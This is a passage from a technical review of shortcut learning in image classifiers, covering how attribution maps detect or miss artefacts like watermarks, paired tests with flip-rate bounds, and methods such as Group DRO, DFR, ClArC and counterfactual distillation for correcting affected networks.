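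| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and normal network, both on clean images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the maps point to the tag when the network relies on it and the reviewer chooses images that contain it. The second row measures false alarms, because a normal network's map should not resemble the tag. The resemblance is only slightly weaker than in the first row, which agrees with Clark and colleagues' later results.

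The third row concerns misses. If the reviewer has only clean images, a high value means that the faulty network's maps look like the normal network's. This is clearly true of guided backpropagation, which had the best score in the first row. For the other methods, the two networks' maps were only weakly similar. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the methods fail to reveal an unknown artefact. This doesn't follow from the numbers alone, because two normal networks might also produce rather different maps. However, a reviewer who noticed a difference would not know that a hospital tag had caused it.

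The misses were more serious for the blurred background, which none of the map methods reliably revealed even when the researchers knew what to look for. TCAV missed it too, although it detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those features, and it was less prone to false alarms. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, TCAV gave similar results for faulty and normal networks.

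The clearest evidence on misses comes from a user study by Adebayo and colleagues. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Each participant saw either SmoothGrad maps, TCAV results, the training images that most influenced the decision, or only the network's answers.

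Participants who had not been warned about artefacts gave the faulty network a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations made them more cautious but did not lead them to reject the network. Among participants who knew about the possible artefacts, only those shown TCAV results rejected it, with a median rating of 2. Those shown SmoothGrad maps gave the faulty network a 3 and the normal one a 4.

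Other experiments with planted features had similar results. Adebayo and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which misses were again the problem, as attribution methods were ineffective for artefacts that people can't easily see. In another study, by Kim and colleagues, the methods often gave false alarms by highlighting irrelevant features, even in simple tasks.

### Information that people can't see

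A reviewer may miss an artefact because the map contains no trace of it, or because the trace is hard to recognise. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these possibilities by replacing the reviewer with a classifier network. For each of three artefacts, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind, then judged whether each of the remaining 60 relied on the artefact, using one explanation at a time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

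On simple pictures of geometric shapes, it was right for 80% of the maps when the artefact was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise over the whole picture. Its accuracy was between 84% and 90% even for pictures without the artefact, when they came from the class linked to it. The maps therefore contain considerable information about the fault, but Cardozo and colleagues conclude that people often can't perceive this information.

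They also criticise the earlier similarity scores. In an artificial example, a perfect map scored 1.000 and pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure in the first row of the table on hand X-rays, so the measure hardly distinguished them. Adebayo and colleagues had reported values close to zero for random images, which suggests that the scale depends heavily on how it is calculated.

This defence of maps has limited practical value so far. The second network learned to recognise each artefact from 70 networks known to rely on it. A developer who doesn't know the artefact can't train such networks, and the study doesn't show that a detector trained on squares would recognise a network that relies on hospital tags.

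### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Supporters of attribution maps can accept much of this criticism by treating a map as a hypothesis that only a change to the image can confirm. In the studies of the horse classifier and the COVID-19 detectors, researchers edited the images to test whether the source tag and the side markers highlighted by their maps affected the models' decisions.

The horse study also provides evidence that maps can reflect more than salience. For the same tagged photograph, the Fisher vector classifier's map emphasised the tag, while the deep network's map emphasised the horse and rider. The tag was equally conspicuous in both cases, so its appearance can't explain the difference. The maps also match the editing test, in which removing the tag affected only the Fisher vector classifier. This comparison is weaker than Clark and colleagues' because it rests on individual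 pictures and two very different classifiers, for which LRP uses different rules.

The padding around the aeroplanes also supports the case for attribution maps. The blue bands have hardly any edges or detail, and people had overlooked them in individual maps. SpRAy led researchers to this unsuspected fault, and the network's scores changed when they padded the pictures differently, which showed that the fault was real.

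Still, a SpRAy group needs the same confirmation as a single map. Clark and colleagues found that the watermark was clearly visible in the strongest pattern of variation across the maps of all watermarked test pictures, for every kind of network. They did not test SpRAy, but their result suggests that SpRAy could group watermarked pictures separately even if the network ignores the watermark. The developer could still use such a group to identify watermarked pictures for an experiment.

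A false alarm from an attribution map takes an experiment to rule out, which is short if the artefact is an overlay that software can switch off. But if the map misses a shortcut, nobody runs an experiment, because there is no hypothesis to test. Maps that show nothing suspicious are therefore weak evidence that a network is free of shortcuts.

Developers can miss fewer artefacts by also looking for suspects in other sources, such as a dataset audit or a list of every overlay the display can produce. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing maps for images that contain the suspected artefact, and for the class linked to it. This helps least with artefacts such as compression traces or sensor noise, which can cover the whole image and leave no particular spot for a map to highlight.

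## Testing a network by adding and removing the artefact

A paired test can check a suspicion that an artefact changes a network's output, whether the suspicion comes from an attribution map, a dataset audit or a list of a display's overlays. The tester copies an image, adds or removes only the artefact in the copy, and compares the network's outputs for the two images. Any difference comes from the artefact or from the editing.

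A tester can add a watermark to an image with the same alpha blending that displays use for icons, changing only the pixels under the mark, as in *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts* (2021). For an overlay on a display, the rendering software can draw the same frame with and without it. Both versions then have to pass through the rest of the display chain with the same settings. If the tester recompresses only one, the two images will differ in compression as well as in the artefact.

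### What to count

The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the predicted class changes. Zhang, Ren and colleagues measured it in *Stable but Wrong* (2026) for a network trained on pictures in which the automobiles carried a small patch. Adding the patch to test pictures of other objects changed 33.5% of the network's predictions, compared with 1.2% for a matched network not trained on patched automobiles.

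A single flip rate can hide very different risks. Suppose a network calls 500 of 10,000 road images "hazard" and the other 9,500 "clear". The tester adds a watermark to all of them, and 100 answers change, so the flip rate is 1%. If all 100 change from clear to hazard, the network raises a false alarm on about 1% of the images it used to call clear. If all 100 change from hazard to clear, it loses 20% of the hazards it used to find. Testers should therefore report a separate rate for each direction:

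hazard-to-clear rate = images that change from hazard to clear / images that the network calls hazard without the mark

clear-to-hazard rate = images that change from clear to hazard / images that the network calls clear without the mark

Whether false alarms on an extra 1% of images are negligible depends on the use. A radiologist loses little time rechecking one extra X-ray in a hundred, but a car that brakes hard on one clear frame in a hundred is dangerous. Missing a fifth of the hazards would be unacceptable in either case.

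Many studies report only the accuracy with and without the mark. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), a watermark on the ImageNet test pictures reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 49.4%. At least 26.7% of its answers must have changed. The flip rate was probably higher, because changes from wrong to right offset some of the loss, and changes from one wrong answer to another don't affect accuracy.

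The mean change in score reveals effects too weak to change the classification. If a watermark lowers a hazard's log-odds from 4 to 1, its probability falls from 98% to 73%. The network still classifies the image as a hazard, but fog or a dirty lens could now change the classification. Increases and decreases can cancel out in this mean, so testers should also calculate the mean absolute change.

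Some networks output positions instead of classes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) describe a network that locates a runway's corners. They note that an error of more than two pixels can shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres. A tester could therefore count a test as failed if adding or removing the artefact moves any predicted corner by more than two pixels.

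Adding the artefact and removing it can reveal different failures. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes networks trained with a coloured patch on some of the dog pictures. As the share of dogs with the patch rose, accuracy fell both on ships with the patch and on dogs without it. A test that only added the patch to ships would have missed the errors on dogs without it, which are the more dangerous ones if "dog" stands for a hazard.

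### How many pairs are enough

If the true flip rate is p and the pairs are independent, the chance of seeing no flips in n pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound with 95% confidence is the rate at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If no decisions flip in 3,000 pairs, the upper bound on the true flip rate is about 0.1%. One flip raises the bound to 0.16%, and three raise it to 0.26%.

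Flips in each direction need to be counted separately. If only 150 of the 3,000 images show a hazard that the network recognises, finding no hazard-to-clear flips puts an upper bound of 2% on the rate of such flips. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 such images with no flips.

A small test set can make a network look safer than the data justify. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that text watermarks did not reduce the accuracy of DINOv2, a network trained on images alone, but did affect networks trained to match images with text. The test set has 50 images per class, so even if no answers for a class had changed, the true rate of changed answers for that class could still be almost 6%.

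Testing many artefacts also weakens the conclusion, because each bound has a 5% chance of being too low. For 60 overlays, a tester can divide the 5% by 60, so that all 60 bounds hold at once with 95% confidence. If no decisions flip in 3,000 pairs per overlay, the upper bound on each flip rate is then 0.24%, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 7,100 pairs per overlay, again with no flips.

### What the bound assumes

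The calculation treats the test images as independent random samples of the images the network will process in use. Successive video frames are nearly identical, so they are not independent. If 3,000 frames come from 30 drives and all the frames from one drive tend to flip together, the test gives little more information than 30 pairs would, and the bound is closer to 10% than to 0.1%. If all the drives took place in summer, the bound doesn't apply to driving in snow.

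The network must also be final, and the test images must be new. A developer who has already used those images to find the artefact or to choose between networks will tend to underestimate the flip rate.

The bound also applies only to the artefact as tested. If every copy has the same logo in the bottom left corner at 50% opacity, the result doesn't cover a larger logo, a different corner or full opacity. The tester can choose the size, position and opacity at random for each pair, within the range that the display can produce. The bound then applies to the average over that range, which can be low even when one setting causes many flips. Suppose the mark can appear in 1,000 positions and always changes the answer in one of them but never in the others. The average flip rate is 0.1%, so 3,000 random pairs have a 5% chance of missing the fault. If the software always puts the mark in that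 position, the real flip rate is 100%. It is safer to separately test each position, size and opacity that the product uses.

### Controls for the edit

A logo can change an answer just by covering part of the object. The tester should therefore also try a neutral patch, such as a plain grey rectangle, with the same size, position and opacity. If the logo flips 3% of the answers and the grey patch flips 2.8%, the network has a general weakness to anything in that place, and the logo's design hardly matters. The random patches in the COVID-19 marker test served the same purpose. The tester can also keep the object visible. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) uses three text layouts, including one along the border that imitates a user interface, and places its large text so that it does not completely hide the main object.

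Tests with text overlays also need a control for the wording. In *When Text Hijacks Vision*, Qi, Cui and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 6,057 samples to compare answers about videos with no added text, with text that contradicts the scene and with text that agrees with it. The agreeing text exposes a model that has merely learned to reject any overlaid text. The researchers also record whether a wrong answer matches the misleading text, which is better evidence that the model followed the text than an arbitrary mistake.

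Removing an artefact can leave a trace, such as a smooth area where a ruler used to be. Two checks can reveal whether the trace matters:

- The tester applies the same removal to equally large areas of images that never had the artefact. The answers should stay the same.
- The tester adds the artefact to a clean image, removes it again and compares the network's output with its output for the original.

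Automatic editing risks changing the object as well as the artefact. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) proposes having people check a random sample of the edits and correcting the flip rate for the faulty ones. Suppose 10 of 100 edits are faulty and three answers flip, a rate of 3%. If all three flips came from the 90 good edits, the flip rate for good edits would be 3/90, or 3.3%.

Alavi also shows how to use the flip rate to limit the possible error rate. The network can be wrong about an edited image only if it was wrong about the original or its answer changed, so the error rate with the artefact is at most the ordinary error rate plus the flip rate. This holds for any type of network, but Alavi's formula adds wide margins for chance. If there is one type of edit, and 3,000 pairs show no flips and 300 checked edits show no faults, the formula still allows about 2.6% for flips at 95% confidence.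 The simpler zero-flip calculation gives 0.1%, but it covers only the flip rate and assumes that all the edits are sound.

### Decorrelated test sets

Some artefacts, such as the noise of a particular scanner, are hard to add or remove convincingly. For these, testers can instead compare groups of unedited images. They divide each class into images with and without the artefact and measure the accuracy in each group. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 images.

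| Group | Images in the ordinary test set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, with mark | 450 | 98% |
| Hazard, without mark | 50 | 60% |
| Clear, with mark | 50 | 70% |
| Clear, without mark | 450 | 98% |

The network's overall accuracy is 94.7%, although it misses 40% of the hazards that appear without the mark. On a decorrelated test set with 250 images per group, its accuracy would be 81.5%. The tester can get the same figure without discarding images by taking the unweighted average of the four group accuracies. The report still needs a separate line for the lowest group accuracy, because readers can't infer the 40% miss rate from the average.

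The rare groups are the most informative but also the hardest to measure. If a network gets 30 of 50 answers right, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 46% and 72%. Delzer and Bender found that such small groups also made validation data unreliable for choosing between corrected networks.

A harsher test reverses the correlation between the artefact and the diagnosis. From a set of 433 chest X-rays, Zhang and colleagues chose training and validation images in which every patient with an enlarged heart had been X-rayed from front to back and every healthy patient from back to front. A network trained on these images scored 97.9% on the validation set and about 40% on a test set with the directions swapped. On an even mix of the two sets, it would have scored about 69%. A network that used only the direction would have scored close to zero after the swap, so this one probably used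 other features as well.

Group comparisons are weaker evidence of cause than paired tests because the groups can differ in more than the artefact. Skin lesions photographed with a ruler may look more suspicious than those without one, and the network may respond to the lesion rather than the ruler. But group comparisons use unedited images, so editing traces can't distort the result.

### Finding patches for a closed network

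A company that buys a network from a supplier may see only its outputs. Rosenzweig and colleagues search for shortcuts in such a network using a second network, or proxy, whose workings they can see. The method requires the training data and knowledge of the task.

Their proxy is a BagNet, which scores each patch of the picture separately (here 17 × 17 pixels) and averages the scores, so the researchers can see exactly how much each patch contributed to "car". They trained it on street scenes from A2D2, a public driving dataset with 41,277 images in which every pixel has a label such as "car" or "building". They labelled a picture "car" if at least 2% of its pixels belonged to cars and "no car" if at most 0.3% did, and left out the rest. The BagNet reached 97.0% accuracy, almost the same as the closed network, a ResNet-50.

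The search has three steps:

1. The researchers select the patches with the highest 1% of "car" scores.
2. They use the pixel labels to discard every patch that shows part of a car.
3. They copy each remaining patch to all 198 positions on a grid over the same picture, one at a time, and count how often the closed network changes its answer to "car".

They also tested random patches without cars and two altered versions of the selected patches. In one, they replaced all the pixels with the average colour, and in the other, they shuffled the pixels. The table gives the results for the closed network.

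| Inserted patch | Mean number of positions (of 198) that changed the answer | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Selected with the proxy | 20.6 | 17 |
| Random, without a car | 11.9 | 7 |
| Selected, average colour only | 8.0 | 1.7 |
| Selected, pixels shuffled | 5.3 | 1.3 |

The selected patches changed the answer at about 10% of positions, compared with 6% for random patches. The edges of a pasted patch can explain only part of this, because the average-colour and shuffled versions also have edges but had much less effect. Without these controls, a tester might have attributed the whole 10% to the content of the patches. The network was most sensitive to patches in the lower part of the picture, particularly on the side of the oncoming lane, and hardly reacted to patches above street level.

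The experiment supports the transfer from proxy to closed network, but only for one dataset, one class and one direction. The researchers selected patches that count towards "car", so the test finds false alarms. Pictures that did contain cars stayed at 100% "car" after the insertions, but other patches might still hide a car. A tester could search for them by selecting the patches that count most strongly against "car". The BagNet would still find only small, local patterns, so it could easily miss a wide banner or a faint trace across the whole frame. It could also miss any shortcut that the closed network learned but the proxy did not.

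### Tests on road and runway images

Recent tests in driving and aviation have mostly changed the scene or the image source instead of adding a watermark. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) examines a network that plans a car's path and had learned to steer around roadworks in its own lane. When the researchers moved the roadworks to the opposite lane or the side of the road, the planner still swerved. When they left the obstacle in place but removed the cones behind the warning sign, it failed to react. These failures correspond to clear-to-hazard and hazard-to-clear flips respectively, although roadworks are part of the scene. The researchers illustrate the failures with three examples, which don't show how often they occur.

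The runway images in LARD 2.0 suit paired tests because five satellite and simulator sources render views from the same aircraft positions. A tester could count how often a detector finds the runway in one version and misses it in another. Bougacha and colleagues instead report average scores for each source. Of their detectors trained on a single source, the one trained on Google Earth Studio images transferred best to most of the other sources.

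The versions do not match perfectly. The same coordinates can appear in slightly different places in each tool, so the researchers had to calibrate the runway corners separately for each source. They also discarded many faulty images, leaving about 110,000 of the roughly 150,000 planned, so some views lack a counterpart.

Valentin and colleagues use differences between four of these sources to examine their landing network's internal activations. They break the activations down into 512 recurring patterns and count a pattern as relevant to the task if it responds in the same way to all four sources. The network's output layer puts almost all its weight on such patterns. This is encouraging, but an artefact that all the sources share, such as an identical overlay, would also count as relevant. A tester would still have to switch the overlay off to rule this out.

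### Combinations and artefacts that nobody tried

Two artefacts can change an answer together even if neither does so alone. Suppose the real signs of a hazard add 3 to the score, and each of two overlays adds 2 when it is present and subtracts 2 when it is absent. With both overlays, the score is 7. Removing one lowers the score to 3, and the answer is still "hazard", but removing both lowers it to −1, and the answer becomes "clear". Removing only one overlay at a time would therefore not change the answer, but the 4-point drop in the score would be a warning.

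Alavi found that a search for four artefacts planted in an image network stopped too early if it ended as soon as no single edit changed an answer. Alavi therefore recommends continuing until no edit changes the score more than a neutral edit does.

A display with 60 overlays has 1,770 possible pairs. Testing each pair on 3,000 images requires about 5.3 million comparisons, which is feasible for a small network. Testing every combination of three would require about 103 million. The tester can reduce these numbers by leaving out combinations that the software never shows together.

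Adding and removing artefacts can't test for one that is missing from the test list, however much computing power is available. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* similarly criticises evaluations based on known shortcuts because they mainly confirm that a network avoids those shortcuts, not that it uses meaningful features. Even a display manufacturer that lists every overlay its software draws can't anticipate every trace that a future camera or compression update will leave in the image.

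## Correcting a network that already relies on an artefact

A developer whose network fails a paired test can often crop or balance the training data and train again. This may not be enough if almost every image of one class carries the artefact, or if nobody can edit it out cleanly. Other methods change how the network trains or correct a trained network.

A successful correction can lower the ordinary test score. In the invented example with hazard pictures, the mark matched the class in 90% of pictures, and the true feature matched it in 80%. A network that ignores the mark gets 80% right whether or not the mark is there, so it scores 10 points lower than the faulty network on ordinary test data. To see the improvement, the developer has to measure the flip rate or use a decorrelated test set.

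### Penalties in the training loss

If the developer knows where the artefact is, they can outline its area in each training image and add a penalty to the training loss. The right-for-the-right-reasons loss, as Delzer and Bender describe it, penalises large attribution scores in areas that are irrelevant to the task. With gradients as the attribution scores, a simple version is:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × Σ mᵢ × gᵢ²

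Here gᵢ is the gradient of the network's score with respect to pixel i, mᵢ is 1 inside the outlined area and 0 elsewhere, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the hazard example, the gradient for the mark is its weight, which is 2.20 without a penalty. A small λ reduces this weight but changes no answers, because the mark still outweighs the true feature. Once λ exceeds about 0.044, the true feature outweighs the mark and decides every answer. Accuracy on pictures without the mark then rises from 50% to 80%, and accuracy on ordinary test data falls from 90% to 80%. A developer who chooses λ by the ordinary validation score will therefore set it too low.

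An attribution penalty discourages a network from using an outlined area of the image. Outlining the area is easy for a logo that software always draws in the same place, but laborious for rulers in skin photographs. The penalty is little use against scanner noise, which covers the whole image. If a watermark lies across the object, the penalty also discourages the network from using the part of the object underneath. Bender and colleagues, in their work on counterexamples, write that attribution methods can miss a network's sensitivity to colour profiles and can't highlight the absence of a feature. The penalty has the same gaps because it relies on attribution.

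### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) needs no outlines. The developer divides the images into groups by class and by whether they contain the artefact. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, whereas Group DRO looks for the network with the smallest loss in its worst group:

minimise [ largest average loss of any group ]

In the hazard example, the best ordinary classifier has an average loss of 0.25. Its loss is 0.10 on pictures where the mark matches the class and 1.67 on pictures where it doesn't. A classifier that gives the mark no weight has a loss of 0.50 in every group. Its average loss is higher, but Group DRO would select it because its worst-group loss is 0.50 rather than 1.67.

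The software trains on all groups at once and gives more weight to those with high losses so far. It requires every training and validation image to be labelled with its class and whether it contains the artefact.

The method can fail because a large network can memorise a small group. If only eight hazard pictures lack the mark, the network can memorise all eight, so the group's training loss falls almost to zero even though the network still uses the mark on new pictures. To prevent this, developers stop training early and strongly penalise large weights. They can also add C/√n to the loss of a group with n pictures, where C is a constant. With C = 1, this adds 0.35 for a group of eight and 0.05 for a group of 392, so training concentrates more on the small group.

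### Retraining the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) assumes that the inner layers already detect the true features and that the last layer merely gives the artefact too much weight. The last layer computes each class score from the activations h of the layer before it:

score = w · h + b

The developer keeps the inner layers fixed and refits only w and b on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. In this set the artefact does not help predict the class, so its weight tends to shrink.

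DFR needs artefact labels only for the balanced set, and retraining takes little time. However, the smallest group limits the size of the set. If the rarest of four groups has eight images, the balanced set can have only 32. If these come from the original training data, the network may have memorised them. Its loss on them is then close to zero, which leaves almost nothing for the retraining to correct. Delzer and Bender had this problem in most of their tests. Using new images would have avoided the problem, but would have given DFR more data than the other methods in their comparison.

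Retraining the last layer also can't help if the inner layers never learned the true features. Alavi used edited images to retrain the last layer of two networks. The first, pretrained on ImageNet, had learned to classify birds partly by the background and a watermark. Retraining its last layer raised accuracy in the worst group from 66.5% to 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network. The second had learned from scratch to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four planted artefacts. Its accuracy in the worst group reached only 19.0% after retraining the last layer, compared with 71.3% after retraining the whole network.

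### Removing the artefact direction

Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), a family of methods that Anders and colleagues introduced, corrects the activations inside the network. The developer estimates the artefact direction v in one layer, scales it to a length of 1, and removes the part of each image's activations h that lies along it:

h' = h − (v·h)v

This operation is a projection. It requires artefact labels for a representative sample of images, including images from the same class with and without the artefact.

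Suppose a layer has two activations, with the true feature along (1, 0) and the artefact along (0.6, 0.8). A clean image has the activations (2, 0). Its coordinate along the artefact direction is 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 1.2, so projecting out that direction subtracts 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.72, 0.96) and leaves (1.28, −0.96). The true signal has fallen from 2 to 1.28, although the image never contained the artefact.

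With the artefact added, the same image has activations (2.6, 0.8). Its coordinate along v is 2.2, and the projection moves it to (1.28, −0.96) as well, so the artefact no longer makes a difference, as intended. But if the later layers report a hazard only when the true signal exceeds 1.5, the network now misses a hazard it used to find in the clean image.

The harm comes from the overlap between the two directions. If the artefact lay along (0, 1), at a right angle to the true feature, the clean image would stay at (2, 0). In practice, an estimated artefact direction often contains some of the true feature. For example, if doctors mostly place rulers next to large lesions, the average difference between images with and without a ruler also reflects lesion size.

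P-ClArC, the version that uses projection, protects typical clean images with a reference point z, the average activations of clean images:

h' = h − (v·(h − z))v

With z at (2, 0), the clean image does not move, but a clean image of the opposite class moves from (−2, 0) to (−0.56, 1.92). The gap between the two true signals shrinks from 4 to 2.56, so the classes are still harder to separate.

Retraining the later layers recovers some of the loss. The projected activations (1.28, −0.96) have a length of 1.6, and a layer that combines both numbers can use that full length. Retraining can't recover the remaining 0.4 of the original signal because the network can't distinguish it from the artefact. The developer must keep the earlier layers fixed during retraining, or the network may learn to represent the artefact along a new direction that the projection does not remove.

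### Limiting the harm to clean images

A more accurate artefact direction reduces the overlap. Delzer and Bender found that estimating this direction from the average difference between images with and without the artefact usually gave better corrections than taking it from a trained classifier.

RR-ClArC, a later variant, leaves the activations alone and trains the network to respond less to the artefact direction:

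loss = cross-entropy + λ × (gradient of the score · v)²

If the last layer's weights are (1, 0), the gradient's component along v is 0.6 and the penalty is 0.36 × λ. With weights (0.8, −0.6), the penalty is zero and the image scores 1.6 with or without the artefact. A very strong penalty therefore leads to the same limit of 1.6 as projection with retraining. With a weaker penalty, the network can keep more of the true signal but remains somewhat sensitive to the artefact.

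RR-ClArC can also correct only selected classes, whereas P-ClArC removes the artefact's direction for all of them. Selective correction is useful when a feature is an artefact for one class but legitimate for another. For instance, printed letters should not count towards "broom" but may reasonably count towards "book jacket".

Reactive ClArC (2024) suppresses the artefact direction only under certain conditions, to reduce harm to useful features. In the example, a correction applied only to images with the artefact would leave the clean image at (2, 0), but it would depend on recognising the artefact reliably. Delzer and Bender left this variant out of their comparison because they considered it too recent.

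All these variants require the developer to choose a layer. In Delzer and Bender's tests, P-ClArC worked best directly after the first layer when the artefact was a bright or dark background. For two versions of a hair-colour dataset, the best positions were the fourth and the sixth. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), which also corrects activations, found that the best layer varied between datasets and network designs. In tests on car pictures, its method removed the influence of backgrounds slightly more completely than that of small objects, whose activations are more closely tied to the features around them. Logos are also small, so they may pose a similar difficulty, but the tests did not include any.

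Editing the input can also reduce accuracy on clean images. *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) trains a filter that alters suspicious parts of a picture before the classifier processes it. On ImageNet, the filter raised accuracy from 52.4% to 61.0% for a network trained with a watermark shortcut. When the training data contained no shortcut, the filter lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.1%, but this 2.8-point drop is the same size as the reported uncertainty of the second figure.

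### Generated counterexamples

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) adds new images to the training data. A counterfactual is an altered copy of an image that changes the network's answer. Bender and colleagues use the method as follows:

1. An image generator alters a training image as little as possible until the network changes its answer.
2. A teacher, who may be a human expert or another program, decides whether the true class has changed as well.
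3. If it has not, the altered image joins the training data with its original label.
4. The developer retrains the network and can repeat the process.

A network might judge whether someone is smiling by the opacity of a copyright tag. The generator darkens the tag on a portrait of an unsmiling person, which changes the network's answer to "smiling". The mouth hasn't changed, so the teacher labels the portrait as unsmiling, and it is added to the training data with that label. Unsmiling faces with dark tags were rare in the original data, which had allowed the network to rely on the tag.

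The teacher doesn't need to know about the tag, and nobody has to label the artefact. CFKD worked even when the tag matched the class in every training image. Group DRO and DFR can't handle that case because they need examples from every group. Bender and colleagues decide when to stop by using feedback accuracy, the share of altered validation images for which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. This is more informative than ordinary validation accuracy when the validation images contain the same shortcut.

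The method requires many judgements. With four altered copies of each of 1,000 images, the teacher has to assess 4,000 pictures. In most of the experiments, a network trained on additional data without the spurious correlation stood in for a human expert as the teacher. Few developers will have such a network, and those with the data to train one could use that data directly. A human teacher also improved the classifier in a small test with pictures of squares. A teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance.

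CFKD also depends heavily on the image generator. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the groups, after correction with each of four generators. The tissue images come from two hospitals and differ in colour by hospital.

| Images | No correction | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 51.1 | 51.1 | 88.1 | 94.5 |
| Portraits with a tag | 51.4 | 79.4 | 62.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |
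| Tissue images | 55.3 | 55.3 | 48.4 | 50.8 | 78.7 |

Only SCE, an earlier method by Bender and several colleagues, worked on all three datasets. Correcting the tissue classifier with DiME or FastDiME made it worse. Before using CFKD on a new kind of image, such as dashboard frames, a developer would have to check that the generator produces useful alterations of those images.

The gains were also smaller for networks built on UNI, a large pretrained network for tissue images. With UNI's layers fixed, CFKD raised accuracy from 70.6% to 75.2%, and DFR to 73.6%. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists correcting pretrained networks as an open problem.

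### Removing watermark patterns from the training images

Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, clean the training images before retraining. Their method, DictXAI, describes an image x as a weighted sum of patterns from a fixed collection, called a dictionary, plus a remainder:

x = α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + α_K d_K + remainder

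Each d is a small pattern, such as a short stroke, and each α is its weight in this image. The software chooses the weights by minimising the following sum, which makes most of them zero:

½ × ||remainder||² + λ × Σ |αⱼ|

An attribution method then measures how much each pattern contributed to the network's output. If one pattern reproduces part of a watermark, the developer subtracts its contribution from every training image and trains a new network. Any network later trained on the corrected images also benefits.

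Schnake and colleagues tested the method by adding a stripe, a dotted line or a small signature to every handwritten "6" in a public collection of digits. They learned the dictionary from the marked images, removed the patterns that overlapped most with the watermark, and trained new networks. On test images where the watermark appeared equally often on all ten digits, these networks scored 0.7 (stripe), 0.0 (dotted line) and 0.2 (signature) percentage points below networks trained on unmarked digits. The best results required removing 2.8%, 5.8% and 1.0% of the patterns, respectively. Several other methods distorted the digits and did no better than the uncorrected network on the stripe and the dotted line.

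For these results, the researchers chose the patterns using a mask of exactly which pixels the watermark covered, as a stand-in for a human reviewer. The test therefore shows only that DictXAI can remove a watermark that someone has already located. The quoted scores are also the best from a range of removal amounts, measured on the decorrelated test set. A developer without such a set would have to choose the amount another way.

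Handwritten digits on a plain background are also an easy case. A stripe has little in common with a "6", but a measuring line on an ultrasound image may consist of the same short strokes as the edges of an organ. Removing those strokes could also erase part of the organ.

### A comparison on nine tests

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that researchers rarely compare these methods with one another, partly because they work under different names and assumptions. Delzer and Bender tested five of them on the same faulty networks, each a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. They used five datasets:

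- squares whose brightness determines the class, on a bright or dark background
- portraits of smiling and unsmiling people, with a copyright tag of varying opacity
- portraits of people with and without blond hair, where sex is the spurious feature
- tissue images with and without breast cancer, where the colours of the two hospitals are the spurious feature
- microscope images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, where size is the spurious feature

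Each dataset except the follicles had two versions, which gives nine tests. In the symmetric version of the tag dataset, 98% of the smiling people had a dark tag and 98% of the others had a faint one. In the asymmetric version, 98% of the smiling people had a faint tag, and the others had dark and faint tags equally often. Each version contained only 800 training and 200 validation images, so the rarest groups had eight training images and two validation images each.

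The uncorrected network for the symmetric tag dataset was 94.0% accurate on the validation images and 51.3% accurate on a decorrelated test set. The next table gives the accuracies after correction, when DFR, Group DRO and the two ClArC methods received correct artefact labels. The columns for all nine tests are averages of the published results.

| Method | Nine tests, group average | Nine tests, worst group | Symmetric tag, group average | Symmetric tag, worst group | Asymmetric tag, group average | Asymmetric tag, worst group |
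|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7 | 22.3 | 51.3 | 7.3 | 59.4 | 1.0 |
| DFR | 68.8 | 35.8 | 57.5 | 34.1 | 58.2 | 1.5 |
| Group DRO | 71.3 | 48.4 | 56.3 | 4.8 | 64.0 | 42.7 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2 | 47.9 | 65.9 | 27.6 | 65.6 | 14.3 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9 | 60.5 | 68.7 | 32.6 | 80.5 | 65.4 |
| CFKD | 84.1 | 63.4 | 79.6 | 51.2 | 86.6 | 84.4 |

CFKD had the highest group average in six tests and the second highest in two. It brought no improvement in the ninth, the asymmetric version of the tissue images, where accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. RR-ClArC also failed on that test, and DFR did best. P-ClArC was less effective than RR-ClArC on average but improved the group average in every test.

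Even after CFKD, the best correction, the worst group's accuracy with the symmetric tag was only 51.2%, hardly better than a coin toss. CFKD raised average accuracy enough to be worthwhile, but the network would still be unsafe wherever that group matters.

The ranking favours CFKD in one respect, because its teacher had learned from data without the spurious correlation. Bender and colleagues also report that CFKD improved networks trained on data with no planted correlation, so some of its advantage probably comes from other things the teacher had learned. However, the competing methods received correct artefact labels, which CFKD didn't need.

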